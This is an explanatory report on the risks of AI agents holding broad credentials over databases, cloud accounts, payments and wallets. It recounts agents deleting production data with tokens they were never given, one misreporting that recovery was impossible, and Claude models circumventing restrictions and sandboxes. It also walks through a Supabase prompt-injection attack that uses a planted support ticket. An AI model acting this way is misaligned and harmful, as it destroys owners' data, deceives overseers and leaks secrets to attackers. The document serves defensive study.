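# Security risks of AI agents with broad permissions over cloud databases, payments and blockchain nodes

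## What an agent's credentials allow and how they come to be misused

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools to achieve a goal. Companies now connect agents to their databases, cloud accounts, payment processors and cryptocurrency wallets. Each of these systems requires a credential, which is a secret, such as an API key, access token or private key, that the system accepts as proof that a request is authorized. With working credentials, an agent can answer a customer, restart a server or pay a supplier unattended. It can also delete customer records or pay a thief, and the database and payment processor will handle those requests the same way.

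### From a sentence to a payment

A language model on its own produces only text. It can suggest steps, but the user has to carry them out, which *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes as the user becoming the model's hands. With tools, the model can carry out steps itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

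Pellworth is an invented online shop for second-hand cameras that accepts cards and digital currency. An employee types that order 4471 arrived with a cracked lens and needs a refund. The runtime, the software around the model, sends the model this message with a list of tools and the arguments each tool takes. The model replies with a structured request containing the name of an order-lookup tool and the number 4471. The runtime queries the database, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests a refund of a specified amount. The runtime attaches Pellworth's payment key, passes the request to the payment processor and reports the outcome to the model, which writes a closing message to the employee. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

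*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a checkpoint at the tool call, describes the tool call as the point where text becomes action. The payment processor receives an ordinary web request with a valid key, and it checks the key. It does not receive the employee's message or the conversation that followed, so it cannot distinguish a refund the employee wanted from one the model invented.

Much of this traffic runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools. The agent's software gets the list of tools from the server, gives it to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. By July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).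 The standard's specification, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving the user.

*AI Identity* (2026), an April review of identity standards, found two gaps. Once an agent has authenticated to an MCP server, it can use every tool on that server without a further credential check, and a tool call carries no verifiable reference to the consent behind it. The July specification partly addresses the first gap by requiring servers to implement access controls and letting them list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. Neither provision gives the server information about why the model made the call.

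### The five credentials

Credentials differ in what they give access to and in how easily their owner can cancel them. An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer. Anyone who has the string can use it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, summarizes this rule as "possession implies usability". An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's behalf, within permissions the user granted, and it often expires. Those permissions tend to be coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives the example of a permission to send email, which does not specify the recipient or the task.

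A database role is an account inside the database with its own list of permitted tables and operations. A cloud role similarly sets permissions for servers, storage and backups. A private signing key, by contrast, is a secret number that its holder uses to sign transactions on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Those computers verify the signature mathematically, and no company can cancel the key or reverse a payment.

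Pellworth's agent holds five credentials, which one busy engineer set up in an afternoon:

| Credential | Why the agent has it | What anyone holding it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Database administrator password | To look up orders and stock | Read, change or delete every table |
| Cloud account token | To restart servers and add storage | Create or delete servers, storage and backups |
| Payment processor secret key | To refund customers | Issue refunds and charges, read payment records |
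| Node-provider key | To check that digital-currency payments have arrived | Query the blockchain and submit signed transactions on Pellworth's account, but not sign them |
| Wallet private key | To pay overseas suppliers | Sign away everything in the wallet |

The node provider in the fourth row runs blockchain nodes, the computers that keep the ledger, and sells access to them.

The second and third columns differ widely, and the principle of least privilege calls for reducing that difference. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Engineers now apply the principle by narrowing a credential's scope, which is the set of operations, resources, amounts and times for which it is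 valid. A narrower scope shrinks the blast radius, which is everything that someone could read, change, spend or destroy by misusing the credential. Pellworth's agent needs to read perhaps two tables to look up an order, but its password allows it to erase every table.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished authentication, which verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, from authorisation, which grants that party access to something. A single API key tends to blur the two. The payment key authenticates Pellworth, and the processor's rules authorise Pellworth to refund any of its orders, but nobody has decided whether this agent, working for this employee, may refund this order. Surapani and colleagues argue that the model's choice to call a tool cannot substitute for that decision, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. *Rethinking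 Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has permission to take.

### Three routes to harm

Misuse of Pellworth's credentials can come about in three ways: the agent errs, an attacker steers the agent, or somebody steals the credential.

An agent can misuse its credentials by mistake, with no attacker involved. It may mistake the live database for a test copy, or try to clear a fault by deleting a storage volume, and its credentials allow the request. The deletion at the software company PocketOS was an error of this kind. Intrusion detection doesn't stop these errors because the request comes from an authorized program using a valid key.

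**An attacker steers the agent.** Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them. Willison, who coined the term, gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) of an email with instructions for an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids. Jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the vendor, while prompt injection lets a third party harm the user.

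Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives the employee's request and the customer's email together, as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may therefore never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

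The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends treating prompt injection as exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, at a computer time-sharing company in the 1970s. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

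Hardy's diagnosis of the compiler applies almost unchanged to agents. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy also noted that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission.

*Proof-of-Continuity* turns the story into a definition with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a present-day example: an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, provides the data. That employee has logged in, whereas someone who submits a malicious support ticket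 to Pellworth may have no account on any internal system and can still act through an agent that has five credentials.

Such an attack can steal data when the agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. He regards almost any tool that can make a web request as a possible way to send data out, even one that only loads an image. Pellworth's agent meets all three conditions because it reads the customer database, reads tickets from strangers and replies by email. A single MCP server can also meet all three, as in the demonstration against the database service Supabase that Willison discussed in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

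The trifecta is a test for data leaks, but an agent that can spend or delete is vulnerable even without all three conditions. A ticket that induces Pellworth's agent to refund a false order or empty the wallet needs only untrusted text and a credential that permits the act. Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to reported leaks by blocking the ways an agent can send data out. That would protect Pellworth's customer list but leave its wallet exposed.

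**Somebody steals the credential.** A thief can use a stolen credential without going through the agent, so those who took OAuth tokens from Drift, a sales chat product, did not need to fool a model. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or in a computer's memory. The token covers all files, database operations and administrative functions because the agent's software asked for every available permission at the start. The attacker can immediately use the most dangerous tools without triggering another permission prompt. Cancelling the token stops every workflow that depends on it.

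The routes to misuse call for different defences. A more careful model makes fewer errors but does not protect against a stolen key. Replacing keys every week gives a thief less time to use one, but it does not stop an agent from deleting the wrong table. If the runtime keeps keys where the model cannot read them, a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal one. It can still make the model request a refund, and the runtime will attach the key as usual. Narrowing a key's permissions helps in all of these cases because it limits what a valid request can do, whoever is behind it.

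### Why an agent is not just another script

Companies have given keys to unattended programs for decades. If Pellworth replaced its agent with a nightly script that refunds returned orders, the script would hold the same payment key, and a thief who stole the key could do the same damage. The agent differs from the script in the mistakes it can make and the ways others can steer it.

An engineer can read a script's code, list every call it will make and limit its key to those calls. Barring a programming flaw, text in a customer's complaint is not treated as instructions, because the script's control logic is separate from what it reads. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent assembles its sequence of actions while it runs, from text that mixes instructions with outside material. No list of its calls exists beforehand. Two paths to the same goal may touch different resources, and the agent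 may learn that it needs a certain table only after reading something else. Pirch and colleagues point out that even the same written instructions can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding context.

Least privilege is harder to apply when an engineer cannot predict which permissions a task will need. An agent with too few permissions can fail, so it is tempting to give it an administrator's password instead.

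Writing "never delete production data" into the agent's standing instructions guides the model but does not constrain it, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text in the conversation can override such an instruction. They propose treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The runtime would act as the kernel, the core program that decides which requests go through. They found that all four of the widely used agents they examined fed trusted and untrusted material into one shared context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's author as concluding that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

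## Agents that misuse valid credentials without an attacker

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a valid credential to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. No attacker was involved. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and its hosting company, Railway, have published accounts that match on most of the sequence of events but differ on whether PocketOS could have restricted the credential's permissions.

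### The PocketOS deletion

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway.

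The agent needed a Railway API token to delete a volume that held production data. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent sent the token, the operation volumeDelete and the volume's identifier in a single web request, and Railway's API deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

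The API did not ask for confirmation. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the API had always run whatever operation an authenticated caller requested. Customers' deployment scripts rely on that. Someone who deleted the same volume in Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, and Railway has since extended that delay to the API.

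The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane restored from the newest copy he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe kept billing newer customers who were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

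PocketOS got all its data back from a copy that neither the agent's token nor Crane could reach. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the older API route had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane published his post before the recovery, so it describes a permanent loss that did not happen. Some later records repeat this error. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated OECD summary, still lists significant data loss. The incident did cause an outage and a weekend of manual work.

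### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root" (root is the account with full control of a computer). He says customers had been requesting scoped tokens for years, and nothing on the page where he created the token warned him that a token for web domains could delete storage. He says he would not have kept it in a file if he had known.

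Abdelwahab describes four levels of access: account tokens, workspace tokens, project tokens and OAuth. An account token gives access to everything the customer owns, a workspace token to one team's projects, and a project token to a single project or one environment within it. The token in the file was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab writes, "The right scope existed, but the flow didn't make it obvious".

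Railway's list contradicts Crane on resources and environments, but largely not on operations. The three ordinary kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no setting that would let one of them change domains but not delete volumes. Only the OAuth level has what he calls granular permissions, and Railway designed that level for third-party apps. If Crane's domains belonged to the production environment, as a company's public web addresses usually do, the narrowest ordinary token for the job would have been a production token, which might well have permitted the same deletion. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but it would not have worked for the job Crane had in mind.

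The dispute also doesn't address how the agent got the token, which Crane had not issued to it. An agent that can read a developer's files can use any secrets in them, so a list of the credentials a company deliberately gave its agent understates what the agent can do. Pellworth's agent officially has five credentials, but if it runs on the engineer's laptop, it may also have a sixth that the engineer forgot about.

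### The written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published the reply as a confession. In it, the agent listed safety rules and said it had broken each one. The agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume.

The model generated that reply as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation, which by then included the rules, the deletion and the owner's question. Readers can check parts of the reply, since the command is on record and Crane confirms that the rules match Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. But they can't tell from the wording whether the guess about staging describes what led to the deletion or is a plausible story the model produced afterwards.

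The rule the reply quotes at most length is more useful as evidence. It forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. One example is a forced overwrite of shared code. The agent's request went to a hosting company and involved no git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover deleting the database, although an engineer would see that its purpose did.

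### Replit and DataTalks.Club

An agent's account of the damage it has done can be wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Beatrice Nolan reported for Fortune, drawing on Lemkin's posts, that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. When he asked about the deletion, the agent said that it had panicked when queries came back empty and that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and recovered the data. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it.

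Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". The company responded by automatically separating development and production databases. The freeze had been an instruction in a conversation and did not change the agent's database access.

In the third case, the owner was watching the agent. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-engineering course site DataTalks.Club, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata. On the night of 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to move another website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records what exists in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer,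 so Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to find and delete the duplicates.

During the clean-up, Grigorev copied the old Terraform state file across, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current one with it. The agent then proposed finishing the job with Terraform's destroy command, saying this would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. Grigorev thought that was logical and let it run. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command deleted the database, the private network and the servers, along with the automatic snapshots. The site held two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a snapshot that did not appear in his console and restored it 24 hours later.

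Fortune (2026) identified a setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause. That mistake explains the duplicates, which did no damage. The damage came after Grigorev corrected the mistake, because the destroy command then had an accurate inventory of production to work from. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform and for relying on backups he had never tested. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he puts more weight on access boundaries than on trying to block every dangerous command.

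The owners of all three databases believed their data was lost but later recovered it, in two cases because the cloud provider held a copy the customer could not see. Three public cases are not enough to estimate how often agents delete databases, especially since people seldom write about the times an agent hit an error and stopped.

### How often agents reach for the more powerful tool

Experiments can measure how often agents misuse valid credentials, but only in simulated work. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios across eight fields, including databases, infrastructure and business. Each scenario gives an agent one task and six tools. Three tools have modest privileges, and the other three have more than the task needs. These more powerful tools might require administrator rights, skip an approval step or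 expose extra data. All six can complete the task, so an agent never has a good reason to pick a more powerful one. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, and the researchers discarded scenarios that failed.

The researchers call an agent's choice of tool over-privileged if a tool with a lower privilege level could also complete the task and the agent has not yet ruled that tool out. Their main measure is the share of scenarios in which an agent makes at least one such choice within five turns. To simulate ordinary faults, they made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection.

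Six of the eleven models tested made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for the small open model Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Infrastructure tasks produced some of the highest rates, including 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2. The researchers suggest that troubleshooting makes drastic operations look like a legitimate response to a fault.

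Errors often led agents to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Similarly, Cursor's agent at PocketOS met an obstacle in a minor task and then used a far more powerful means of getting past it. The benchmark is less demanding in one respect, because it gives the agent every tool at the start, whereas Cursor's agent had to find its token.

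Yang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was AgentAlign, an existing safety-training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced one small Qwen model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A Mistral model's rate of such choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. A model can learn to refuse a request to commit fraud without learning to choose a read-only database tool when that is enough for a lawful request.

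A written instruction to use the least privilege necessary helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Further training worked better. The researchers showed models worked examples of cautious tool choice, then rewarded them in simulation for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised early escalation. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3-8B took an unnecessary privilege fell to 27.02%. A small reasoning model reached 18.93%, the lowest rate among the retrained models. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use barely changed.

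### Telling the agent what each tool can do

Agents may make these choices because they do not know how much power a tool carries, which its description may not make clear. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by labelling every tool in the same 544 scenarios with a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In one scenario, an agent must record an employee's new manager. The normal personnel tool carries the label "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edits the employee database directly, skipping the usual checks, carries "administer, cost 8/10".

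The researchers ran eight models under five conditions: no signal, the labels, a least-privilege instruction, both, and a control label giving the tool's typical response time. The first call to each modest tool failed and the second succeeded. In the table, "early escalation" means using a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones, and "safe completion" means finishing without using any powerful tool. The table covers six of the eight models, and its figures are percentages of scenarios.

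| Model | Early escalation, no signal | With labels | With instruction | With both | Safe completion, no signal | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
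| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

The labels reduced early escalation and the response-time control did not, so the content of the labels mattered, not just the extra text. But much of the improvement came from agents escalating later instead of not at all. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B escalated early in 19.3 percentage points fewer scenarios, but escalated late, after each modest tool had failed once, in 15.1 points more. A second try at any of those tools would have worked. DeepSeek's total use of powerful tools rose with the labels, from 62.9% to 71.3%. The written instruction, which tells the agent to retry at the same level first, turned more of these runs into safe completions, and combining it with the labels worked best for most models.

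A weakness of the June measure is that it doesn't count the use of powerful tools after an agent has tried each modest one. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 without any signal escalated in 18.0% of scenarios, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks much safer than the other models in the table, partly because in most scenarios it tried each of the three modest tools once, received three errors, and stopped with a report of the failure. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks without any signal. This way of failing suits the owner of a production database, but a company paying for finished work may be tempted to choose a more persistent model or to instruct this one to keep trying.

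The figures are too imprecise for a detailed ranking of models. Llama-3.1-8B escalated early in 55.9% of scenarios in June but 12.9% in October, when a different group ran it with different software and a different order of tools. In the October runs, it often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. Both studies used tasks of a few steps and simulated tools, not live databases.

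### What better models change

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in their own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and gave few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved.

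Two of the four kinds, the token-or-fee cases and the link-shortening, follow the same pattern as the benchmark results: the agent gets around a barrier to finishing its task. The form submission is a different problem. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Anyone can fill in such a form, so narrowing the agent's credentials would have made no difference, but limiting which websites it could reach would have. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

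A month later, in November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which was much less likely than Mythos 5 to make an error very close to the PocketOS one. Anthropic deliberately weakens a model's sandbox, the isolated space in which it is supposed to work, and tests whether the model will use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Access to Mythos is restricted, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

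The model at PocketOS came from an older generation and did poorly on a related test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's published results for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In coding tasks where testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Opus 4.6 went on to act destructively 40 to 48% of the time, and Mythos Preview 18 to 25%. Testers choose such openings to provoke the behaviour, so these rates don't describe everyday use. In routine monitoring, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.

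So a company that moves from an older model to a current one should expect fewer accidents, perhaps far fewer. Crane's complaint that he was already using the best model on sale was fair in April, but by November a much better-behaved one was available.

Even a low rate of misuse can lead to incidents if opportunities arise often. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a 3.1% chance of misusing an outside credential would have about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 22 opportunities. At a rate of 39%, the chance would be 63% after two. A rate just under 0.01% still allows nearly 100 events in a million completions, and a busy company's agents can reach that volume quickly. Test results may also make the model look safer than it is. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes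 its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A company also doesn't always know which model its agent is using. Anthropic's safeguards block some cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 and return an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. Other companies choose small open models because they are cheap, and in June those models had the worst rates. Larger models are not always safer, either. In October, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model escalated early more often than the 8-billion-parameter one (63.4% against 56.6%). Pellworth could switch its agent to a safer or less safe model with one line of configuration, but the database password would still let the agent erase every table.

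Before the migration at DataTalks.Club began, Claude advised Grigorev to keep the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's. He combined them anyway to save five or ten dollars a month, so the destroy command he later let Claude run could delete both.

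## Databases and instructions hidden in stored records

A company's database contains a lot of text that strangers wrote. Pellworth's database has support tickets, product reviews and delivery notes, and customers can add to all of them without logging in to the database. When Pellworth's agent looks up a ticket, it reads that text using a credential that also gives access to every other table. Someone who wants other customers' data can therefore put instructions in a ticket and wait for the agent to read them.

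### Row-level security and the accounts it does not cover

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, runs two checks before it returns data. A grant determines whether an account, which PostgreSQL calls a role, may read, insert, change or delete data in a table. A row-level security policy then determines which rows the role may read or change. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database checks each row against the policy's condition and skips those that fail. If an administrator turns on row security for a table but writes no policy, ordinary roles see no rows.

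Suppose Pellworth's website lets customers view their orders. A policy on the orders table could require the customer number in each row to match that of the logged-in customer. Supabase's *Row Level Security* compares this to adding a WHERE clause, which filters rows, to every query. If customer 812 requests all orders, the database returns only customer 812's orders, even if the website's programmer forgot to filter them.

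PostgreSQL never applies row-level security policies to superusers or to roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute, and it normally exempts a table's owner too. Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers, gives each project a role for anonymous visitors, a role for logged-in users and an administrative role called service_role, which has full access and bypasses every policy. Developers need such a role for tasks such as a nightly job that totals sales, which has to read every customer's orders.

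Supabase's *Securing your data* tells developers to use service_role keys only on their own servers, never in browser code, where anyone could copy them. That advice protects against theft, but not against instructions planted in a message that an agent with the key will read.

### From a support ticket to a private table

Willison describes an attack, published by researchers at General Analysis in July 2025, that shows how this could happen at a company that runs its support desk on Supabase. The researchers set up a database with row-level security and connected the coding tool Cursor to it through Supabase's MCP server.

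The attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for the coding agent to read a private table called integration_tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The database stores the ticket like any other. Later, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent queries the ticket table as service_role and retrieves the attacker's message. If the model follows the instructions, the agent reads integration_tokens, which it can do because no policy applies to service_role, and inserts the contents into the table of support messages. The attacker can then reopen the ticket and read the company's tokens.

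The developer's agent could query the private table, which the attacker could not do directly. According to *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, the human support worker in the scenario could not query it either. The agent's access made it the confused deputy. The ticket itself provided a way to send data out, the last part of the lethal trifecta.

The episode was a demonstration, although the same survey calls it the "Supabase Incident" and describes it as something that happened to a developer. Supabase's reply of 16 September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), states that there were no reports of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. A leak could still have gone unnoticed, because the database would record such a theft as ordinary queries from an authorized account.

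*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how agents use data, points out that escaping special characters, a standard remedy for SQL injection, doesn't solve the problem of instructions hidden in stored records. A request to copy some tokens into a ticket is legitimate if it comes from the developer and an attack if it comes from the ticket, even if the wording is identical.

### What each remedy stops

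Supabase accepted the main point in its reply. The writer at first wanted to dispute the setup, because a careful company wouldn't connect an agent to live customer data, but concluded that many people who build apps with AI work directly on their production databases.

The reply did object to the charge that MCP bypasses row-level security, stating that the policies "remain fully enforced" but adding that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as this one did. Both statements are accurate, but PostgreSQL's enforcement of the policies did not restrict this agent because it was using a role they don't cover.

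The attack succeeds only if the planted text reaches the model, the model follows it, the query returns something valuable, and the result gets back to the attacker. Supabase's recommendations interrupt the attack at different points.

**Read-only access** stops the agent from inserting the tokens into the ticket, where the attacker read them in the demonstration. It also prevents the agent from deleting or altering records in response to planted text. But the agent can still follow the ticket's instructions and fetch the tokens into its conversation. Pellworth's agent answers customers by email, so it could send the tokens that way. Supabase writes that prompt injection remains its main concern even in read-only mode. Developers also have to switch the mode on, although Supabase includes it in the connection addresses its dashboard generates.

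**Separation from production data** takes effect earlier in an attack. Supabase advises developers to connect agents only to development databases, or to copies with the personal data disguised. If an agent working on invented records follows an attacker's instructions, it will find nothing worth stealing. The attacker's ticket probably wouldn't be there either, since real customers write to the live system. The protection disappears if someone fills the test database with an unaltered copy of production. Separation also rules out many of the jobs companies want agents to do. Pellworth's agent, for example, needs live data to tell a customer where a parcel is.

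**Marking returned data as untrusted** is meant to stop the model from obeying instructions hidden in that data. Supabase's server wraps query results in a warning not to follow any instructions inside them. A Supabase engineer wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that the published attacks stopped working after this change, even against the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, but called it a mitigation and said prompt injection remained generally unsolved. An attacker can keep rewording a ticket until one version works, so a successful test against known wordings is weak evidence that the warning will stop the next one. In its September reply, Supabase reported that these warnings, along with experimental classifiers for dangerous content, reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

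**Manual approval** can stop the attack at either of the harmful queries. Cursor and similar tools can show each tool call to the user and wait for permission. A developer who asked for a list of tickets and sees a request to read integration_tokens has good reason to refuse. This works only if the developer reads the whole request, including any part off the edge of the screen. Supabase warns that users will get tired of approving calls, and advises against choosing "always approve". Manual approval is also impractical for an agent that answers customers overnight, when nobody is available to approve its calls.

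Ordinary database permissions would have stopped the attack in the demonstration without relying on the model's judgement or the developer's attention. If the agent connects through a role that can read support tickets but has no grant on integration_tokens, PostgreSQL returns an error when the agent requests the tokens, whatever instructions the ticket contains. The agent could still leak one customer's ticket to another, and row-level policies become useful again for preventing this.

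Supabase's September plans included tokens with permissions for individual tools and data, and an MCP server that would follow an app's existing row policies. Supabase has since launched a hosted MCP server, but in its documentation in May 2026, it still told developers who registered a connection manually to grant write access to every available scope. In its reply, Supabase also recommended CaMeL, one of several designs that keep untrusted text from influencing which tools an agent uses.

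### How often agents obey planted instructions

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success rates across a wider set of tasks than the Supabase demonstration or the engineer's tests. Its test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to 10 real MCP servers with a total of 122 tools. The tools manage cloud infrastructure, databases, files, email and Notion workspaces, and many act on live outside services. The servers run inside an isolated container that the researchers can reset after an attack does damage.

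GrantBox uses a language model to write its test requests. It picks two to five servers at random, and the model checks whether a realistic job could involve all of them. If so, the model writes the request and lists the tools the job should need. GrantBox discards any request with the same tools and purpose as an earlier one. It generates attacks similarly but uses at most two servers, assuming that attackers prefer short routes, and then rewrites each attack to include a plausible reason for the action.

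The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 attacks. Just over a third of the attacks tried to extract data, and about a quarter tried to disrupt infrastructure. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen attacks, giving 500 cases for each model in each of two modes. In the step-by-step mode, known as ReAct, the agent chooses its next tool after seeing the last result. In the plan-first mode, it writes a complete plan before it starts.

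The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | All attacks, step by step | All attacks, plan first | Data destruction, step by step | Data destruction, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 71.2 | 87.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6 | 74.6 | 95.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6 | 82.6 | 97.7 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 85.8 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 93.2 |

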